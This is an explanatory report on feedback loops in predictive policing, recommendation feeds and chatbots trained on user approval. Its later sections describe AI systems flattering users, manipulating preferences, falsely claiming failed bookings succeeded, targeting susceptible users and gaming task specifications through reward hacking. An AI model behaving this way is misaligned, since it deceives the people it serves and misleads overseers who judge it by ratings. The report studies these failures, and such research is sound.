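An urn model with two constant crime rates leaves out most of what happens in a city. Semsar and colleagues replayed Baltimore's recorded crimes for 300 days from 1 January 2019. Each day an algorithm placed 40 or 400 officers, and each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood. The next day's data included the detected crimes and, in half of the settings, a random 40% of all crimes to represent residents' reports.

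The study compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, the older practice of patrolling wherever recent crimes cluster. In all eight settings, PredPol spread officers more evenly over neighbourhoods than a hot-spot method based on the past month. But the distribution became less even over time in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with that hot-spot method, and in three with a hot-spot method based on a longer history. A department that replaces prediction software with hot-spot maps may therefore still have the feedback loop.

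The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. When the researchers used only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods. When they used all types of crime, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. The shift also sometimes reversed because the locations of crimes kept changing, whereas crime rates in the urn model are fixed.

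Chapman, Grylls and colleagues found that hot spots formed in simulation even when the crime data were completely random. But their simulation sent police only to the ten highest-ranked areas, and Semsar and colleagues point out that the limited number of patrols, rather than the model, may have produced the hot spots.

The Baltimore simulation also assumes that patrols never prevent crime. If they do, more patrols could lead to fewer recorded crimes, and the loop would be damping.

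### What the field studies tested

*Algorithmic Policing*, a working paper by Jabri (2023), comes closest to measuring this effect. It studies an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. On 20 November 2019, police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used for its forecasts. PredPol kept calculating the old set of target boxes, each 500 feet square, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with similar boxes that they never received.

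Serious property and violent crime was lower in the boxes that officers received, by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30% of the average. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring boxes. Calls about gunfire rose by about 0.5 per 1,000. PredPol used both kinds of record, so the drop in serious crime would lower later forecasts for a patrolled box, and the extra gunfire calls would raise them. The drop was at least five times as large as the rise, which suggests that the loop in this jurisdiction was damping on balance, although the margins of error are wide.

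The gunfire calls also cast doubt on the urn model's assumption that reports do not depend on patrols. Residents may call more readily when police are nearby, and officers may call in shots they hear themselves.

Recorded traffic incidents also appeared to rise, though the evidence was weaker. These forecasts did not use traffic incidents as an input. If a department's forecasts did include such offences, over which officers have wide discretion, the same effect would make the feedback loop reinforcing.

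Jabri also found unequal effects by race. In and around the patrolled boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. The study had no data on officers' movements, so it measured the effect of telling them to patrol a box. It tested how forecasts affect records but did not follow the new records into later forecasts.

The Los Angeles randomised trial is often cited as evidence against bias in predictive policing. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target boxes drawn by either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made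 about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but so much more crime occurred there that arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

This comparison is a good test of whether the algorithm's maps led to more biased arrests than the analysts' maps on the day they were used. It could not have detected a loop that built up over months, because days with each kind of map alternated in the same divisions, so any distortion in the records would have affected both. The forecasts also relied on reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, for which the loop should be weakest. To test for the loop, a trial would have to use the algorithm continuously in some divisions and not at all in others, and measure crime in both without relying on patrols.

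The news organisation The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol crime predictions for 38 US cities and counties. In at least 32 of them, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted neighbourhoods than of the whole jurisdiction. PredPol's chief executive replied that people in those neighbourhoods reported more crime. The predictions alone cannot settle that dispute, because neither side had a measure of crime independent of police records. The analysis measured who was targeted, but it provides little evidence about whether earlier patrols had caused the targeting.

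The Markup looked for effects on policing in 11 departments that supplied arrest data, and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. Almost no department would say where its officers had gone. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed that officers responded to fewer than 2% of predictions. If those records are even roughly complete, officers mostly ignored the software, so the loop hardly operated there. The records also show that a typical department is far from having the patrol data that the urn correction requires.

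Some places did have the conditions for a reinforcing loop. PredPol said it advised departments not to forecast offences that depend on officers' discretion, yet Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related crime.

Software that scores people can create a similar loop. Chicago's "heat list" used arrest data, among other things, to identify people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the 2013 pilot, found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers used it to look for suspects. A new arrest could then have raised a person's later score, but showing that this happened would require separate evidence.

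None of these studies followed the full loop from forecasts to patrols to crime records and back to forecasts. The case for a runaway loop is strong for offences that police mostly discover themselves, if officers follow the forecasts. For crimes that victims report, Jabri's results are evidence against such a loop.

### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Stand-alone prediction software has largely disappeared from US policing, according to the R Street Institute's July 2026 overview, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where PredPol was founded, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

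Poor accuracy was another problem. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) describes a check of 23,631 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield. The check excluded predictions with a recorded police visit, since the visit might have prevented the crime. R Street Institute recounts that the predictions almost never matched a reported crime.

The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reported that Geolitica's customers have moved to SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunfire detectors. SoundThinking said the Geolitica algorithms it planned to adopt did not include crime prediction, but it had bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018. Forecasting now tends to be one feature of larger police software packages, alongside camera feeds and facial recognition. British police forces are trying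 out AI to predict crime hot spots, according to SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI*.

Some newer uses rely on quite different data. In September 2026, a post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted an investigation by 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity. The units pass tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. The published account does not establish that the results of those stops go back into the analysis, but if they did, the data would consist entirely of discoveries, which is the worst case in the urn model.

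Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned predictive policing systems that profile a person to forecast whether they will commit a crime. The ban does not address the feedback loop in the urn model, which comes from forecasts about places.

### The same gap in lending and hiring

Ensign and colleagues note that lending and hiring have the same structure. Like the bank, an employer sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Suppose it hires only from groups in which it expects at least half of recruits to succeed. It believes that 80% of one group and 40% of another would succeed, when the true figure for both is 60%. It hires from the first group, sees 60% succeed and corrects its estimate, but it hires nobody from the second, so its estimate for that group stays at 40%.

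Weighting can help here only if the employer sometimes hires from the group it rates lower. If it hired one in ten of that group's applicants at random, it could count each of them ten times. With a strict cut-off it hires none of them, so it has no data on the group to weight. Lenders sometimes have a substitute, because an applicant whom one bank refuses may borrow from another and repay. Like residents' reports in the urn model, those repayment records provide data on cases the system did not select, as long as the other bank does not refuse the same people.

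## Do recommendation feeds change the people whose clicks they learn from?

A social media feed has the same gap in its records as the bank and the employer, because it collects reactions only to the posts it has shown. It may also change its readers, who can pick up new interests from what they see, and its writers, who can learn which posts spread.

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response to a tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Engagement is a proxy for what users value, and platforms rely on it partly because they can seldom ask users directly. Eighteen specialists at a workshop,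 most of them from industry, saw much unused potential in signals other than engagement but found that the data for these signals were often too scarce or too poor (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, 2024).

The feedback loop has four steps:

1. The feed ranks posts by predicted engagement.
2. Users mostly see, and react to, the posts near the top.
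3. Their reactions become training data for later rankings.
4. Publishers, politicians and other users notice which posts do well and make more like them.

This loop could have three separate effects. If a user clicks on a few football posts, the feed may show more football and less of everything else, which narrows the user's exposure. The user may come to like football more, which is a change in preferences. Publishers may also produce more football posts, and this change in supply reaches people who never clicked on any.

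The evidence that feeds narrow what people see is weaker than the popular idea of a "filter bubble" suggests. X (formerly Twitter) lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one that shows only accounts they follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds, so the algorithm slightly widened these users' exposure. People's own choices can narrow exposure more than the algorithm does. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the new feed was less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side.

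### Why a feed can gain by changing its users

A program that predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a learning system would do the latter without its designers intending it.

The researchers' simplest test had no users. In each round, a model guessed two random numbers, each averaging 0, and its penalty was the squared error. The best guess for each number was therefore 0. But if the model guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A model that always guesses 0 has an average penalty of 2 per round, 1 for each number. A model that always guesses just over 0.5 for the first number and 0 for the second has a higher penalty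 on the first, about 1.25, but no penalty on the second.

Ordinary training, which reduces the error in the current round, almost never led to the higher guess. The researchers then changed only the training method, keeping accuracy as the goal. They added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often ended up guessing high. A model that guessed high by chance had easier numbers to predict later, so it scored well and the procedure copied it.

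Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Each recommendation raised a user's interest in the topic at the top of the page, and types of user who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and the interests changed more overall. Because the researchers built some drift into the simulation, the result isn't evidence of how easily real readers change. It does show that an apparently technical choice about training can increase the drift.

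The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating models among separate copies of the environment, so that no model benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the guessing test but not on the simulated news site.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied a more direct incentive to shift users' preferences. They simulated users whose preferences could move around a circle. At some places on the circle, users chose less randomly, which let a recommender earn more engagement. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over a series of recommendations moved most users' preferences to one such place. A recommender trained only on immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

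The researchers scored the content users chose in three ways: by users' preferences at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time (engagement) | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
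| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but what it showed people had no value to them when judged by their original preferences. A company that looked only at engagement would have chosen it over the other two. The penalty prevented most of the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. It would also discourage welcome changes, such as a listener's discovery of jazz, because it penalizes any unfamiliar shift.

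In work on performative prediction, this is called "steering", meaning that a model does better by changing the data than by fitting them. The same incentive can arise when a chatbot trains on its users' ratings. Carroll and colleagues note that companies including YouTube and Meta had worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the incentive is not purely hypothetical. But they chose a simulation in which manipulating users would increase the system's reward, and warned that this is not true of every real setting. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether such manipulation happens on real platforms.

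### How publishers responded to Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The best-documented case of a feed changing the supply of content began in January 2018, when Facebook tried to make its News Feed healthier by favouring what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri, then the head of News Feed, said the aim was for people to connect more with each other and consume less media in isolation (*Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, 2018). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

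*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), reports that internal documents also gave a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook measured success with a point system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. A holiday photo with 200 likes would score 200 points, and an article that provoked seven significant comments would score 210, before adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

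The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. According to one memo, people also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in Facebook's surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that nearly all white people supposedly say, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

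Political parties described the same pressure. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the algorithm. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

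The people who gave these accounts had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its opponents may like to blame an algorithm. Still, similar accounts came from several countries, and a party gains little by admitting to Facebook that it has become more negative. The accounts are good evidence that some publishers and parties changed what they posted, but they don't show how much the total supply changed, because the 80% figure is one team's estimate, not a count of posts.

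Facebook's staff proposed several fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted would attract comments and shares as they passed along chains of users. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed the boost for those categories in spring 2020. According to an April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it meant "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI stood for meaningful social interactions). Complaints had reached the company, as a damping loop requires, but it judged the fix by MSI, the measure that had caused the complaints.

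In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told The Wall Street Journal that for sensitive topics the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The company denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed.

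Content suppliers can also adapt when a platform tries to fix a problem. When Instagram restricted harmful searches in 2012, accounts promoting self-harm and eating disorders adjusted to the new rules and gained popularity, as Matias and Wright (2022) recount in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*.

### What experiments on real feeds found

The strongest version of the claim is that feeds make people more hostile or extreme, and that these people's clicks then make the feeds more hostile or extreme too. Researchers have tested parts of this chain, mostly in the United States.

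Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking favours hostile posts. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten latest tweets from the accounts those users followed. The users then rated the tweets without knowing which feed each came from. They reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 SD small and 0.8 SD large.

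Ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt somewhat worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets. They liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall but liked the ranked political tweets less, so engagement was a poor proxy for what these users wanted from political content. The audit compared feeds at only one point in time, so it could not show whether any changes in readers lasted.

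The largest experiments on attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and Guess and colleagues found that they saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the content that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and again found no measurable effect on attitudes. A third experiment removed reshared posts, the material that Facebook's own staff had worried about, and it did not change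 attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

These results are strong evidence against a large, quickly reversible effect of those features on individual users. They are weaker evidence about how people formed their views, because most participants had already used ranked feeds for years.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this difference on X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. Switching it on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, while switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarization (dislike of the other party relative to one's own).

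The accounts people followed offer one explanation for the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative ones. They kept following them afterwards, so those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed. In the small group that supplied feed data, chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts if the user had spent the experiment on the ranked feed. This is direct evidence of a return path, in which the feed influenced whom people followed and that changed what later feeds contained. However, people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so the follow lists may not explain the whole asymmetry.

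Two other teams used browser extensions to re-rank feeds without the platforms' help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic views up or down in people's feeds on X. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

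Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Some raised posts that showed curiosity or compassion, for example, and one added news from reliable sources. Together they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The effect on the study's full index of polarization was only 0.027 SD. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

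| Experiment | Participants | Length of change | Effect on feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | More than 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | About 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
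| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The two re-ranking studies also suggest that a feed can hold attention without promoting hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes, compared with the platforms' own rankings.

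### What these experiments could miss

All five experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people among many millions, and publishers had no reason to respond to so few. If the ordinary algorithm had already changed what publishers produced, that change reached both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them could not reveal it. The Los Angeles policing trial had the same limitation, because both kinds of patrol day drew on the same crime records.

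A feed can also affect people through their friends' posts. If a calmer feed makes someone in an experiment post fewer insults, part of the benefit goes to friends outside the experiment, who still use the ordinary feed and post under its influence. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so their study probably captured the lasting effect on individuals. Newsrooms and political parties may take much longer to adapt, and would do so only if the ranking changed for most of their audience.

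Suppose a new ranking reduces polarization by 0.027 SD when one person receives it. If everyone received it, friends and publishers would respond too, and each round of responses would return some fraction of the effect, called the gain. The total reduction would be 0.034 SD with a gain of 0.2 and 0.27 SD with a gain of 0.9. If publishers worked against the change, with a gain of −0.5, the total would be only 0.018 SD. An experiment on scattered individuals would find about 0.027 SD in every case.

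Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than the one they measured, because less polarized people share less polarizing posts and creators would have new incentives. This is plausible, and *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which engagement ranking amplifies polarization over time. But the model shows only that such a loop is possible, and the experiment could not have detected one, so neither is evidence that the loop is strong. American partisans' dislike of each other has been growing for about four decades, and Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm only in 2016, so feeds cannot have started the trend.

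A better test would change the ranking for a whole country or language and count what publishers post before and after. Facebook could have run such a test, since by April 2020 it was reducing the boost for reshares in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. But Hagey and Horwitz report no measurement of how publishers there responded.

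## What does training on users' approval do to a chatbot?

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so training it on users' approval can change what it writes, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. One likely result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

### How approval becomes a reward

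A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to continue text from a very large collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT:

1. Developers train the model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models.
2. They give the model a prompt, and it writes answers.
3. Reward signals score each answer, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and on whether users like it.
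4. The training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Repeating the last three steps many times is called reinforcement learning. When people's judgements supply some of the scores, developers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers commonly train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward.

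The judgements can come from paid raters or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users' clicks cost the company nothing. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, whereas a user's messages contain clues about what that user will approve of.

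Approval can be an imperfect proxy for benefit. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer at once, but may not know for months whether the advice was good. Someone who asks a chatbot to book a flight may not see that the booking failed. Many people also like to hear that they are right. Paid raters have similar weaknesses. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that raters who lack expertise in a subject judge answers by their fluency, confidence and length.

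### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The bank's loan model had a similar problem, because routes that were harmless separately could together push the gain above 1.

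Before the launch, the company's tests on fixed sets of questions looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

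Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against good metrics. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well.

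Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

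Every part of this process could work as designed and still produce a sycophantic model. Training made the model give more of the answers that users liked, and the A/B test correctly showed that users liked the result. But users' approval was both part of the training signal and the main reason to launch, so the A/B test had the same blind spot as the training. The tests on fixed sets of questions did not depend on users' approval, but none measured sycophancy. Only the expert testers had the impression that something was wrong, and OpenAI overruled them.

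Fortune noted that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, already ruled out flattery. The updated model broke a specification of sorts, but there was no faulty line of code to fix. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. That message may have made the flattery worse, but in its longer account OpenAI attributes most of the problem to the training.

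The episode went through the feedback loop only once. Earlier users' clicks shaped a model, and later users' approval led to its launch. For the flattery to grow further, approval of the new model would have had to train the next one, and OpenAI rolled the model back before that could happen. Public complaints acted as a damping loop within days, even though the company's measurements had been favourable. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that constant praise becomes irritating over many answers, but a thumbs-up rates only one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, similarly admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

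The correction was incomplete. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, which OpenAI kept because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

User preferences may have shaped GPT-4o well before April. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that the model had learned from side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. It also reported that early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If that account is right, users came to prefer a model that did little better on those tests.

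### Why a model may flatter only some users

The year before, Williams and colleagues had tested what happens when training on user feedback continues for many rounds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and collected new ones.

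Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do things such as take drugs.

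At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users do so. Even when these susceptible users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

Suppose that 90% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 30% approve of flattery, while 20% of susceptible users approve of honest advice and 95% approve of flattery. A chatbot would then get the most approval by flattering only the susceptible users.

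| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 90% | 20% | 88.6% |
| Flatters everyone | 30% | 95% | 31.3% |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 90% | 95% | 90.1% |

If the chatbot flattered everyone, it would badly hurt the company, which would notice quickly. Approval is highest when the chatbot flatters only the susceptible users, but overall approval then rises by just 1.5 points, which the company could mistake for a modest improvement in quality.

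Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as the original. Mixing in safety examples did not help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

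The experiment does not show how often this happens in real products. No real people took part, the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and the descriptions of susceptible users often hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting still appeared when the researchers removed the hints of gullibility, and harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. The GPT-4o episode later showed that real users' feedback can push a released model towards flattery, although OpenAI's account gives no evidence that the model targeted particular users.

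A reward's side effect can pass from one released model to the next, as a harmless case from 2026 shows. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on this reward mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train new models, so several versions of ChatGPT developed the habit. The reward came from a model rather than users' clicks, but a habit of flattery could spread in the same way.

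### Feedback that works without retraining

Approval can also change what a chatbot does even when nobody retrains the model. A model's answer depends on its context, the text it is given, which may include reactions to its earlier answers. Suppose a shop's chatbot drafts a reply to complaints, receives a customer satisfaction score and rewrites the reply to raise the score. After several rounds, the reply may score higher but promise refunds that the shop does not give.

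Pan and colleagues described this kind of loop in 2024 as in-context reward hacking. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found related behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. After reflecting repeatedly on their earlier attempts at a task, the models could game its specification by meeting the stated criteria in a way that defeats their purpose. They had not been specially trained to do this.

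This type of loop can happen within a single session, much faster than one that requires a new model. A developer who tests only the model's first answer would miss the problem, because it develops over later rounds of feedback.

### What flattering answers do to people

Sycophancy does much of its harm by changing what users believe and do, whereas the Flash Crash program could cause harm without changing anyone's mind. The best experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026).

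The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

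For the general advice, the rates count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, and fewer than a third of a typical model's answers did either. Models also endorsed users more than people did when the answers were counted in other ways, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its exact size.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

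| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, supportive v. critical reply | Willingness to repair, supportive v. critical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

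Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these effects, even though they trusted it less than the same reply labelled as human. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

These differences compare support with criticism, so they do not show how much support alone affected people. Some of the gap may exist because criticism made participants feel more at fault. The study had no neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as support. In the live chats, the model took its assigned side regardless of what had happened. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, so the supportive answer could have been more accurate for them.

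In the live chats, people rated the supportive model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trained on such ratings would reward answers that made people less willing to repair a relationship. However, the "dependence" in the study's title refers to what people said after one conversation about using the model again. The study did not track whether they did.

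### How users rate such conversations in practice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. An AI model classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them.

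Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. Some users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Others asked it to decide whether a partner was abusive and accepted its judgment.

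The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted or made value judgements against their own values, and these users often expressed regret.

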